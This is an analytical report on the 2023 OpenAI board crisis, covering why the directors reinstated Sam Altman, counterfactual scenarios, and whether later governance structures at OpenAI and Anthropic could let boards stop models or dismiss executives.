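The directors would not need to be sure that the threat was real in order to settle. If they saw an even chance that everyone was bluffing and would stay, or that only 10 per cent would stay, the expected value of holding out would be 55, and they would still settle.

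In the next table, also invented, each pressure lowers the share of staff the directors expect to keep.

| Pressure added | Expected share who stay | Value of holding out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 per cent | 100 | Hold out |
| Altman's allies and senior managers campaign for his return | 80 per cent | 80 | Hold out |
| Buyers hesitate over the share sale | 75 per cent | 75 | Hold out |
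| Microsoft offers everyone a job | 45 per cent | 45 | Settle |

In this example, Microsoft's job offer comes last and tips the directors' decision, but the campaign is also necessary for a settlement. Without the campaign, 65 per cent of employees would stay and the directors would hold out. The trouble over the share sale is not necessary, because without it 50 per cent would stay and the directors would still settle. In reality the effects would not simply add up, because some employees wait to see what their colleagues do.

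Microsoft's offer would have made employees likelier to leave, and it could also have raised the number the directors needed to keep. The directors might have thought it worse for the staff to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority, than to scatter. If losing everyone to Microsoft were worth −20 to the directors instead of zero, holding out would be worth 100s − 20(1 − s), which is more than 60 only if s is above two-thirds.

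The terms of Altman's return also matter, because he asked for less on Tuesday than on Saturday. Suppose the directors valued Saturday's terms at 40, Tuesday's at 60, and refusing any deal at 45, because they expected to keep 45 per cent of the staff. They would have refused the first deal and accepted the second. Altman's concessions may therefore also have been necessary for his return.

If a small group of researchers was worth far more than its share of the headcount, the directors' position was less safe than the example suggests. The directors would also have been less willing to settle than in the example if they thought OpenAI under Altman was worth very little, and a director who valued that outcome at zero would have held out as long as anyone stayed. Toner's remark that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission suggests she could at least imagine thinking this way.

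### The order of events

Talks about Altman's return began on Saturday, before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job. By then senior researchers had resigned, investors were complaining and the share sale was in doubt. That pressure was enough to make the directors negotiate but not to make them reinstate Altman, and on Sunday night they appointed Shear instead. They agreed to take Altman back on Tuesday night.

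The investors, the senior managers and the threatened share sale were putting pressure on the directors before they chose Shear. Those pressures may have been necessary for the settlement, but they cannot by themselves explain why the directors refused on Sunday and agreed on Tuesday. Between those two days, Microsoft made its public offer, employees signed their letter, Sutskever changed sides, Shear threatened to resign, and Altman softened his terms.

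Microsoft's offer came first, and the employees relied on it in their letter. At 10:45 a.m. in New York, less than eight hours after Microsoft's announcement, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that Sutskever was threatening to quit. For most of that time it was night in San Francisco. Hundreds of people are unlikely to have gone from indifference to a threat of mass resignation overnight, so Microsoft probably gave employees who were already angry another place to work.

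Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the new subsidiary by Saturday evening, so Altman went into Sunday's talks with an outside option that was not yet public. Nadella was mediating those talks, and he or Altman may have hinted at this option to the directors. If so, the directors knew on Sunday that Altman might take his colleagues to Microsoft, and that was not enough to stop them from turning him down.

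The pressure that had built since Friday might have led the directors to give in on Tuesday even if Monday had been quieter. Still, the sequence of events is good evidence that the offer and the letter together tipped the decision. Their separate effects can't be determined from the sequence, because they came only hours apart and the letter depended on the offer.

### Without Microsoft's offer

Some employees would have left anyway. Four senior people resigned on Friday without a public job offer, and dozens more announced their resignations after Shear's appointment. California Insider reports that Nadella testified he was "very concerned" employees would "leave en masse". Competitors would probably have recruited many of OpenAI's researchers.

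Those researchers did not need Microsoft to find work. Campbell testified that about half her team left OpenAI rather than take another job there, according to a trial report on Sarkari Forms. The comparison is limited because OpenAI had eliminated the team, so its members had to change jobs either way.

Leaving would have been slower and harder, though. Altman could have started a company with money from investors such as Khosla, but he would have had to find computing power and rebuild the models without Microsoft's licence. Employees would have had to choose between a start-up that did not exist yet and jobs at different competitors. The directors could have used the delay to explain themselves and perhaps persuade some people to stay.

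Without Microsoft's offer, Campbell and anyone else who signed to keep the staff from going there would have had less reason to sign, though they might still have worried that OpenAI would fall apart.

Toner's testimony that the offer "changed the calculus" is the best direct evidence, because she was one of the people deciding. We can be fairly confident that the directors would have held out beyond Tuesday without the offer. The odds that Altman would have stayed out for good are close to even. A longer dispute would have given the board more time to recover, but more employees might have found other jobs.

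### Without the pending share sale

Altman would probably have returned even without the employee share sale planned for that winter. Many who signed the letter had probably joined too recently to sell, and the sale gave those who could sell a reason not to resign.

Thrive and the other buyers would have had less leverage without a purchase to call off. But they were already pressing for Altman's return on Saturday and Sunday, and the directors refused. Investors would also still have had existing stakes to protect.

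This is the firmest of the four judgements, but it applies only to the sale. If OpenAI's staff had owned no equity, they would have had less to lose from the company's collapse, and Microsoft would have had no valuable units to replace. Employees might have been less alarmed by the dismissal or more willing to leave. The evidence does not show which effect would have been stronger.

### With a full public explanation

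The employees, Nadella and Shear all wanted to know the directors' reasons. A detailed statement on Friday might have kept some people neutral for a few days. It would also have given employees who already distrusted Altman reasons to cite when colleagues asked them to sign.

Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone else at the company, yet both signed the letter. They feared that the company would collapse, and a fuller account of Altman's conduct would not have removed that fear.

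The directors' evidence would also have been challenged. Altman could have answered publicly, and reporters would have asked Kwon and Lightcap about episodes that Sutskever had never checked with them. If either had contradicted the memo, the explanation might have hurt the board. The explanation would have been more persuasive if Murati had been willing to repeat her complaints to the staff.

An explanation would probably have reduced the number of signatures, but it is unlikely to have saved the dismissal by itself. This is only moderately certain, because nobody has tested how employees would have reacted to the evidence on that first afternoon. By Monday an explanation would have been much less useful, because employees would have read it after most of their colleagues had threatened to leave and could easily have taken it for an excuse.

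### With an interim chief executive who backed the board

Murati could have helped the directors more than a written statement would have, because the staff knew her, she ran much of the company, and she could describe Altman's conduct from experience. Instead, she kept Altman informed about the board. According to Fortune, when he texted her to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

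An interim chief executive who supported Altman's removal could have reassured customers and asked researchers to wait for an investigation. Nadella would also have had someone at OpenAI to work with besides Altman's supporters. This could have mattered most on Friday and Saturday, before employees had organised and while Microsoft was still preparing its plan.

Shear's appointment is a poor test of the idea, because he arrived after two days of turmoil and did not know the staff. By Tuesday he was helping to arrange Altman's return. Shortly before the settlement, Altman wrote that he was about to speak with Summers, Taylor, Shear and the board, according to messages reproduced by Internal Tech Emails.

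It is hard to name a better candidate for interim chief executive. Kwon and Lightcap wanted Altman back, and Friedman and Wang turned the board down. Sutskever knew the evidence, had the researchers' respect, and defended the dismissal to the staff on Friday. But he signed the employee letter three days later, and Piedmont Exedra reports that he also voted to reinstate Altman. If the directors had appointed him, they might have lost his support as well.

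A committed insider with a detailed explanation would perhaps have given the board a better chance of keeping most of the staff than any other change within its control. But this is the most speculative of the four counterfactuals, because such a person may not have existed. The directors could at least have asked Murati beforehand whether she would defend the decision, and if she had said no, they would have had good reason to wait.

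### Founders who did not return

Travis Kalanick, the co-founder and chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, resigned in June 2017 after five large investors, led by the venture capital firm Benchmark, demanded it. The investors could not vote him out because he and his allies controlled most of the shareholder votes, but they had enough leverage to make him leave. OpenAI's directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman but not enough leverage.

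Uber was losing billions of dollars and would need more capital, which its investors could make hard to raise. OpenAI needed capital too, but its largest backer and several of its venture investors wanted Altman back, and anyone thinking of financing the company without him would have known that.

More than 1,000 Uber employees also petitioned for Kalanick's return, but the company employed well over 10,000 people, and no large employer had promised to hire them all. They could not have taken Uber's drivers and passengers with them either. Uber's problems had been public for months, through an engineer's account of sexual harassment and an outside investigation of the company's culture, so employees could see why investors wanted a change. Kalanick kept a seat on the board, but Uber hired Dara Khosrowshahi as chief executive that August.

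The investors' opposition was probably important, but Uber differed from OpenAI in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate its effect. An older case suggests that investors' opposition to a founder is not enough to protect a company. Chicago Booth describes how American fund managers, who controlled 30 per cent of the shares, opposed a generous option package for Maurice Saatchi, chairman of the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi, in 1994. Saatchi left, and several key executives followed him. With his brother Charles, they founded a rival that soon won many of the agency's important accounts.

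OpenAI was more like the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi than like Uber. The agency depended on people who could take their client relationships elsewhere, and OpenAI depended on researchers who could take their knowledge to a company with a licence to OpenAI's technology. The fund managers got rid of Maurice Saatchi, but the agency they had invested in was badly damaged. OpenAI's directors might have kept Altman out, with similar damage to the company.

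## What the reversal shows about safety charters

The four directors who dismissed Altman had a duty to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its business, and they gave way within five days. This may not have been a failure of the Charter, because the Charter contains several promises and it is not obvious that the directors were trying to enforce any of them.

### Two promises

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." In the next sentence, it predicted that it would need "substantial resources" and promised to "minimize conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders" that could get in the way of benefits for everyone. So OpenAI's leaders already saw that the interests of staff and backers might conflict with humanity's. The following year, they began giving both groups claims on future profits.

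OpenAI also worried that developers competing to build artificial general intelligence first would have no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building it before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

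Somebody would have to decide that a rival had good values, took safety seriously and would probably succeed within two years, but the Charter does not give anyone that job. In 2023 the nonprofit parent's board could have made that decision by voting that a rival qualified and telling the chief executive to make a deal. He might have disagreed, and he would have known more than the directors about how close either company was to succeeding. If he had refused, they could have dismissed him. The researchers would then have had to abandon the work that made their equity valuable, and Microsoft might have had a veto if the deal was a merger.

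Nobody is known to have invoked this promise in November 2023, but the directors did try the sanction meant to enforce it, and it failed. Their merger talks with Anthropic looked a little like stopping to help a rival, but the public testimony describes them as a way to find new leaders for OpenAI, not as a judgement that Anthropic was about to succeed.

Outsiders could do even less to enforce the Charter. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce a nonprofit's duties. An attorney general would have a stronger case under OpenAI's certificate of incorporation than under a statement of principles like the Charter. Investors had agreed to put the Charter ahead of profit. That agreement protected directors who put the Charter first, but it gave investors no way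 to make them do so.

### How far the dismissal was about safety

The directors' public complaint was about Altman's candour. They did not try to stop a model or delay a launch, and WilmerHale later found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. However, some of the statements the directors distrusted were about safety reviews.

Microsoft's unapproved release of GPT-4 in India had also worried the board. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that the model itself was not a huge risk, but that the lapse mattered because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

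Toner's testimony helps explain why directors might care so much about honest reports. Robertson and colleagues noted that she called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry" and said there was no clear-cut way to test whether they were safe. If tests can't settle whether a model is safe, directors need to know what the staff tested, what they skipped and what worried them. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

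Other complaints had little to do with safety. McCauley discussed an allegation that Altman had lied to another director about whether she wanted Toner off the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. That would be a serious matter on any board, whatever the organization's purpose.

The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, suggest that the directors acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission required it, but allow that they may simply have disliked Altman. The testimony supports an explanation between these two, that the directors did not trust Altman and dismissed him partly because they would later have to trust him about more dangerous models.

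This limits what we can learn from the episode, in which a board removed a popular chief executive and gave almost no reasons. It offers no direct evidence of how a board would fare if it ordered a halt to one model and showed its researchers alarming test results. Such a board might do better, because the researchers could check the evidence and would keep their boss. Or it might do worse, because halting a profitable product could cost investors and staff more than a change of chief executive.

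### The argument about destroying OpenAI

After the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if he did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Jason Kwon accused the board of violating its fiduciary duties. It "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die," he said, according to a New York Times account that Fried and Reiter quote. A director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

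Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that the director was Toner. He remembered her saying that destruction *was* consistent with the mission, and thought she had put it "even more directly than that". The newspaper's wording means something different and may be closer to what she said, since Sutskever was recalling a tense meeting almost two years later.

The Charter supports the principle that OpenAI's destruction "could be consistent" with its mission. It says OpenAI would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve the same result, so the company's own survival was never the goal. Similarly, a charity that exists to cure a disease should be willing to close once another laboratory has found the cure. The claim that OpenAI's destruction *was* consistent with the mission that weekend is much stronger, because it implies that humanity would be no worse off without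 the company. One of the former directors later described the aim of the dismissal as strengthening OpenAI, which fits the weaker claim better.

The executives could have quoted the Charter too, since it commits OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. OpenAI could hardly do that without researchers. But Campbell, who agreed under cross-examination that commercial products required huge amounts of computing power, said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", The Mendocino Voice reported.

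Toner's answer, as reported, also leaves out that most of the researchers would probably have continued similar work elsewhere, beyond the nonprofit's control.

The exchange shows a general weakness in the board's main power, dismissing the chief executive. Suppose directors value a company at 100 under a chief executive they trust, and at 100 − *h* under the present one, where *h* is the harm his conduct does. If dismissing him has a probability *p* of destroying the company, which they would then value at zero, dismissal is worth 100(1 − *p*). This is better than keeping him only if *p* is less than *h*/100.

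If Altman's conduct does 50 units of harm, the directors can accept a risk of collapse of up to 50 per cent. If it does 5 units, perhaps because he let one fairly safe model skip its review, a risk of 6 per cent is too high. He could therefore do many things that each cause 5 units of harm, and no single one would justify dismissing him.

OpenAI's directors weighed the incidents together, which is roughly the logic of dismissing someone for "a pattern of behavior". But a pattern is hard to explain to 770 anxious employees, because each incident sounds minor when described separately and the employees are being asked to accept a risk to the whole company.

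The power is also weak as a threat. A board could warn its chief executive that it will dismiss him the next time he withholds a safety report. But if both know that dismissing him might destroy the company, he can reasonably doubt that the directors would take that risk over one report. Directors who didn't mind losing the company would be more believable, and Toner's remark could have had that effect, but it was of little use against employees who had somewhere else to go.

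### Toner and McCauley's case for regulation

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand profit incentives, and that governments must therefore regulate AI. They had joined OpenAI's board hoping its structure could be a model for other companies. They saw the departure of senior safety staff after Altman's return as a bad sign for OpenAI's attempt at self-governance.

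Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who had replaced them on the board, rejected their account in the same magazine a few days later. Taylor and Summers relied on the WilmerHale review and said they had found Altman forthcoming in about six months of working with him. They also pointed out that the model behind ChatGPT had been available for months before the chatbot's release, so the board's ignorance of the launch was less alarming than it sounded.

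Taylor and Summers had reason to defend a chief executive they had already endorsed. Murati, who worked under Altman for most of 2024, testified that the old problems continued after his return. According to Robertson and colleagues, she said he put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. As the head of a competitor, she also had an interest of her own.

In any case, the reply does not address the argument about self-governance. Even if Altman had been perfectly candid with the new board, the old board still couldn't remove him when it thought he wasn't being candid.

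Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, had reached a similar conclusion in the Harvard Business Review in December 2023. In a passage that Fried and Reiter quote, he argued that AI companies need so much cash that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". In 2020 he and Lucian Bebchuk had explained that directors of ordinary companies favour shareholders over everyone else because investors appoint them and their pay often depends on the share price.

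Neither incentive applied to OpenAI's independent directors. This part of the design worked, because they dismissed Altman even though employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Any part the profit motive played in the directors' defeat came through its influence on other people.

### Mission drift without shareholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title from a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use for the way public companies lose their social commitments over time. Suppose a company refuses to use a profitable but dirty process, and a bidder who would use it offers shareholders a high price for their shares. Each shareholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the result, so she may sell even if she would prefer the company to stay clean. Directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the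 dirty process before a bidder can.

This could not happen at OpenAI in the usual way, because its investors had no votes to sell. The chapter argues that OpenAI guarded against the wrong people, weakening shareholders while giving its staff and Microsoft large stakes in its profits. It calls these two groups "superstakeholders". Unlike ordinary shareholders, who can only sell, they could cripple OpenAI by withdrawing skilled labour or computing power. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

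The chapter identifies the right groups, but its description of employees as "profit-driven" is less well supported, and its account of the process is openly speculative. Many who signed the employee letter probably could not have sold shares that winter, and Campbell signed out of concern for safety. Employees with no equity could still have resigned together. The idea of superstakeholders therefore explains the board's vulnerability better than it explains the staff revolt.

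The distinction affects which remedies would work. One idea in the chapter is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. The chapter raises two objections: whoever measures safety would have great influence over pay, and some dangers might appear only long after the usual three-year period for such awards. Safety-linked pay would also have done little to restrain employees at OpenAI who already believed they were saving a safety-minded company from ruin.

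After the crisis, OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to Gioino (2026) in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, dates the cut to the 2024 version, which is a single sentence about benefiting all of humanity. But OpenAI's web articles used "safe" and related words 64 times in 2022, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024, according to Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*. These are raw totals, so some of the growth may come from OpenAI publishing more.

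*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, sets out five principles for OpenAI's work. They omit the Charter's fiduciary duty to humanity and its promise to stop competing. Altman wrote that OpenAI might at times have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He did not say that the new principles replaced the Charter, but they show how easily a company can publish a new list of commitments that leaves out the awkward ones.

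Campbell thought the board had drifted too, and testified that its new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was still better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

Randall Jackson, one of OpenAI's lawyers, also defended its commercial success. He told the court that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of the mission that it could not afford to pursue. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, answered that it could have had more money if the board had done its job, The Mendocino Voice reported. Neither man addressed the nonprofit's control of the company. A charity with $200 billion can pay for a great deal of safety research and still be unable to dismiss the chief executive of the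 company that produced the money.

### Whether the directors wasted a sound design

Another interpretation is that the directors were at fault. On this view, OpenAI's structure worked as intended. It gave independent people the legal power to remove a chief executive they did not trust, and no investor could stop them. The directors then used that power hastily, without checking their evidence or having an insider who would defend the decision. Schizer's testimony supports the first half of this argument. He told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities, and that a board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission.

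WilmerHale's criticisms and Sutskever's own account of a rushed process support the second half.

But the design itself was also flawed, as McCauley's testimony about candour suggests. The directors relied on Altman for the information they needed to supervise him. More experienced directors could have relied on him less by hiring their own staff or hearing directly from the deployment safety board.

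It is harder to see how the directors could have stopped the employees from leaving. They might have persuaded more of them to stay, but nothing in the structure gave the board the power to keep people whom Microsoft was willing to hire. Such a structure offers little protection in a dispute between the board and the staff, because it works only when they agree.

### Directors who answer to nobody

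Fried and Reiter think the danger lies in the board's independence. They argue that directors like OpenAI's, whom they call "self-appointed mission guardians", may do too much, since they answer to nobody and have no incentive tied to how well they serve the mission. This is in addition to the risk most critics worry about, that such directors will give in to commercial pressure and do too little.

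Their other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies created a board of independent directors to protect its social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they thought sales there conflicted with the mission. Boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever securities by American states followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel indefinitely. Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble", because the directors had hurt the investors and also produced the opposite of what they wanted.

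Fried and Reiter see the same result at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, yet Altman stayed, while Murati and Sutskever eventually left to start competing companies. OpenAI may have become less safe as a result. They doubt that any of this would have happened under directors who answered to people with money at risk.

The best argument that the staff and Microsoft were right to resist is that the employees probably understood better than the directors what losing Altman would do to OpenAI, and that somebody had to be able to stop a small group willing to risk the company. Delaware's attorney general could not have acted within a week.

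The record supports only part of this argument. The investors recovered, and the share sale went ahead at the price agreed before the crisis. Murati and Sutskever both had serious complaints about Altman before the dismissal and might have left anyway. Directors who answered to investors would probably have avoided the crisis, but they would also have had less reason to act on complaints about safety reviews. Two companies are a small sample. The paper is also not entirely independent: Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes it covers, and Summers commented on it.

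The staff and Microsoft were also no more accountable to the public than the directors were, and neither had a duty to humanity. Most employees had not seen the case against Altman, and Microsoft had a $13 billion commitment to protect. They reversed a dismissal that might have been reckless, but they could have reversed a well-justified one in the same way.

Fried and Reiter disagree with Toner and McCauley about what went wrong, but both pairs conclude that the public cannot rely on companies to restrain themselves. Fried and Reiter expect few companies to choose such powerful guardians after two public failures. One or two companies with such guardians would not help much anyway, because rivals would rush to take any profitable opportunity those companies gave up.

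Regulation is difficult too because, as Chesterman (2025) writes in *Silicon Sovereigns*, most governments outside the European Union have avoided new laws for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. Chesterman describes a "mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI. OpenAI's directors faced much the same mismatch, since they wanted to restrain the company but had too little leverage. A government has one advantage over them, because an engineer can escape a charity's control by moving from OpenAI to Microsoft, but a national law would apply to both employers.

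## Whether later governance designs would hold

Governments intervened at OpenAI after the crisis as supervisors of a charity rather than as regulators of AI. Altman's dismissal and return set off the company's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI first planned to end its nonprofit parent's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for changes, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions on which Delaware agreed not to object.

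Anthropic has a different design, in which an outside trust elects most of the directors. Neither company is known to have had an open fight between its board and chief executive under these rules, so any judgement about how the rules would hold up depends on legal documents and a few decisions made in 2026.

### The Foundation's control of OpenAI

OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with its own board, now runs OpenAI's business. The OpenAI Foundation owns a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the corporation needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets.

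The other shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The Foundation would then choose the replacements. It started with 26 per cent of the equity and Microsoft with about 27 per cent. If every share carries one vote, the other shareholders would have needed about 90 per cent of the votes outside the Foundation to remove a director it wanted to keep, which they could not have reached without Microsoft.

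The Foundation's percentage stake falls when OpenAI sells new shares. Not For Private Gain (2026) puts the stake at close to $200 billion, roughly 23 per cent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by investors that spring. Dilution makes it slightly easier for other shareholders to remove a director, but it does not affect the Foundation's right to appoint one.

A large stake also gives the Foundation more to lose. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year, and the money for its future grants depends on OpenAI's value. Directors facing a mass resignation could now argue that backing down would protect billions of dollars for curing diseases. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this rewards speed when caution might serve the public better.

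### The same people on two boards

The Foundation's power to replace the corporation's directors is less useful if the same people sit on both boards. In October 2025 seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the corporation's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, attends the corporation's board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance".

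David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Foundation later appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, to its own board only. If nobody has left, the Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom are also directors of the corporation. Altman is on both boards, and Taylor chairs both.

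Christiano's appointment appears to meet Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors stay off the corporation's board. California's wording differs slightly, requiring "at least one current NFP director", besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. This could mean that someone who was already a director in October 2025 had to leave the corporation's board. Either way, Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine directors to form a majority.

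The overlap matters because the two boards have different duties. Foundation directors must serve the mission. On "safety and security issues", the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, but on other matters they also weigh shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it distinguishes safety and security issues from other matters.

If the directors again stopped believing what Altman told them about safety reviews, stopping a model would clearly be a safety decision. Dismissing him might not be, since WilmerHale did not count even the 2023 dismissal as a safety decision. If the corporation's directors treated the dispute as an ordinary management question, they would have to consider how much money shareholders would lose if the staff left. In 2023 the directors could disregard that loss unless it harmed the mission.

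The directors could avoid this problem by acting as the Foundation's board and replacing any of the corporation's directors who refused to dismiss him. But the two boards share most of their members, so the directors would mostly be replacing themselves. The California agreement requires annual training for people who serve on both boards, which might help them remember which duty applies but would not make them more willing to defy their chief executive.

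Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). His explanation leaves out November 2023, when four directors tried to do so and failed. Their failure is stronger evidence for his conclusion than if the board had never tried.

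### The committee that can stop a release

The Foundation's most useful new protection may be its Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs and Christiano has joined. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require changes and stop a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The corporation must also sign a contract that effectively gives the committee a right of approval over its safety and security actions.

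The committee existed before the restructuring, but the attorneys general made it harder to weaken. It must remain part of the Foundation, and the Foundation must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

Stopping a release is a much smaller step than dismissing the chief executive. If a company is worth 100 units, a 6 per cent risk of destroying it is an expected loss of 6, which is too much to accept to prevent 5 units of harm. A month's delay that loses 1 unit would be justified to prevent the same harm. Employees would also have less reason to revolt over a delay than over a dismissal.

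Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said that its requests for more data had held up other releases and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony and counts it as evidence that OpenAI is complying with this part of the agreements.

Executives may have cooperated because they knew the committee could order a delay if they refused, or because it asked only for delays they were willing to accept. Kolter did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted, so his testimony fits both explanations.

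The committee may also lack the staff to find problems on its own. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation works full-time on overseeing the corporation. The Foundation can demand access to OpenAI's models, research and employees free of charge, and if the two sides disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. This is a strong right, but using it requires someone who knows what to request. At the trial, Taylor described the corporation as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

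Not For Private Gain campaigned against the restructuring, so it has reason to look for shortcomings. Much of its criticism is about missing information, and OpenAI could answer it by publishing the committee's contract, its staffing and a list of its interventions.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep the company to its public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company listed its shares, describes the trustees as independent people with no financial interest in the company. They are supposed to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

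Anthropic named the five founding trustees in 2023: Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures and Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Matheny and Christiano later left, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in 2025.

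The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) explains that ordinary shareholders can't outvote either group.

If the board decides by simple majority, the trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, over the objections of the other three, but all four would have to vote for it. If one of them changed sides under pressure, as Sutskever did at OpenAI, the trust could replace that director. OpenAI's independent directors had no outside body that could do this for them. The trustees also do not sit in meetings with the chief executive, so his colleagues would have fewer opportunities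 to pressure them.

The directors the trust chooses do not have OpenAI's special rule for safety decisions. They may care a great deal about safety, but as directors of a public benefit corporation they cannot ignore the shareholders.

Stockholders may also be able to overrule the trust. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a large enough majority of them could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Since the listing, employees other than the founders have had a class of shares that carries a vote only on "certain limited matters". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave, when the trust would take control.

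If he is right, an alliance like the one that defeated OpenAI's board would have a legal right to do something similar at Anthropic. Altman and his colleagues had to threaten to leave because they had no votes, whereas Anthropic's founders and staff might be able to vote while keeping their jobs. A vote would be less chaotic than the events of November 2023 and might stop reckless trustees, but it would give little protection to trustees who were right about an unpopular decision.

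Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than AI safety in particular. The founding trustees' backgrounds partly support this, since three of the five came from organisations that mainly work on global health or charity. Trustees with that background may be good at judging an executive's honesty, which was the issue at OpenAI, but less able to judge a technical argument about a model.

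### Who has the final say

Most AI companies' published safety policies would not help a director find out who can stop a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

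The policies were often unclear about who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Companies also tended to write that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, which commits them to very little. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75 per cent.

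A director could get information from that executive or an internal auditor as well as from the chief executive. An officer whose job includes reporting bad news to the board would have less reason than Murati had to hide those reports.

Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies wrote rather than what they did, and acknowledge that some scores involved judgement. A company might have a good committee but a vague policy, and OpenAI may be an example. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's main safety policy had not changed since April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

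Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, set a stricter test. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, with accountability if they fail to act. They want companies to answer three questions publicly:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
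- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An adequate answer would name a person and a date, give a number that others can check, and cite a power to stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. They write that an untested power to stop is only a claim.

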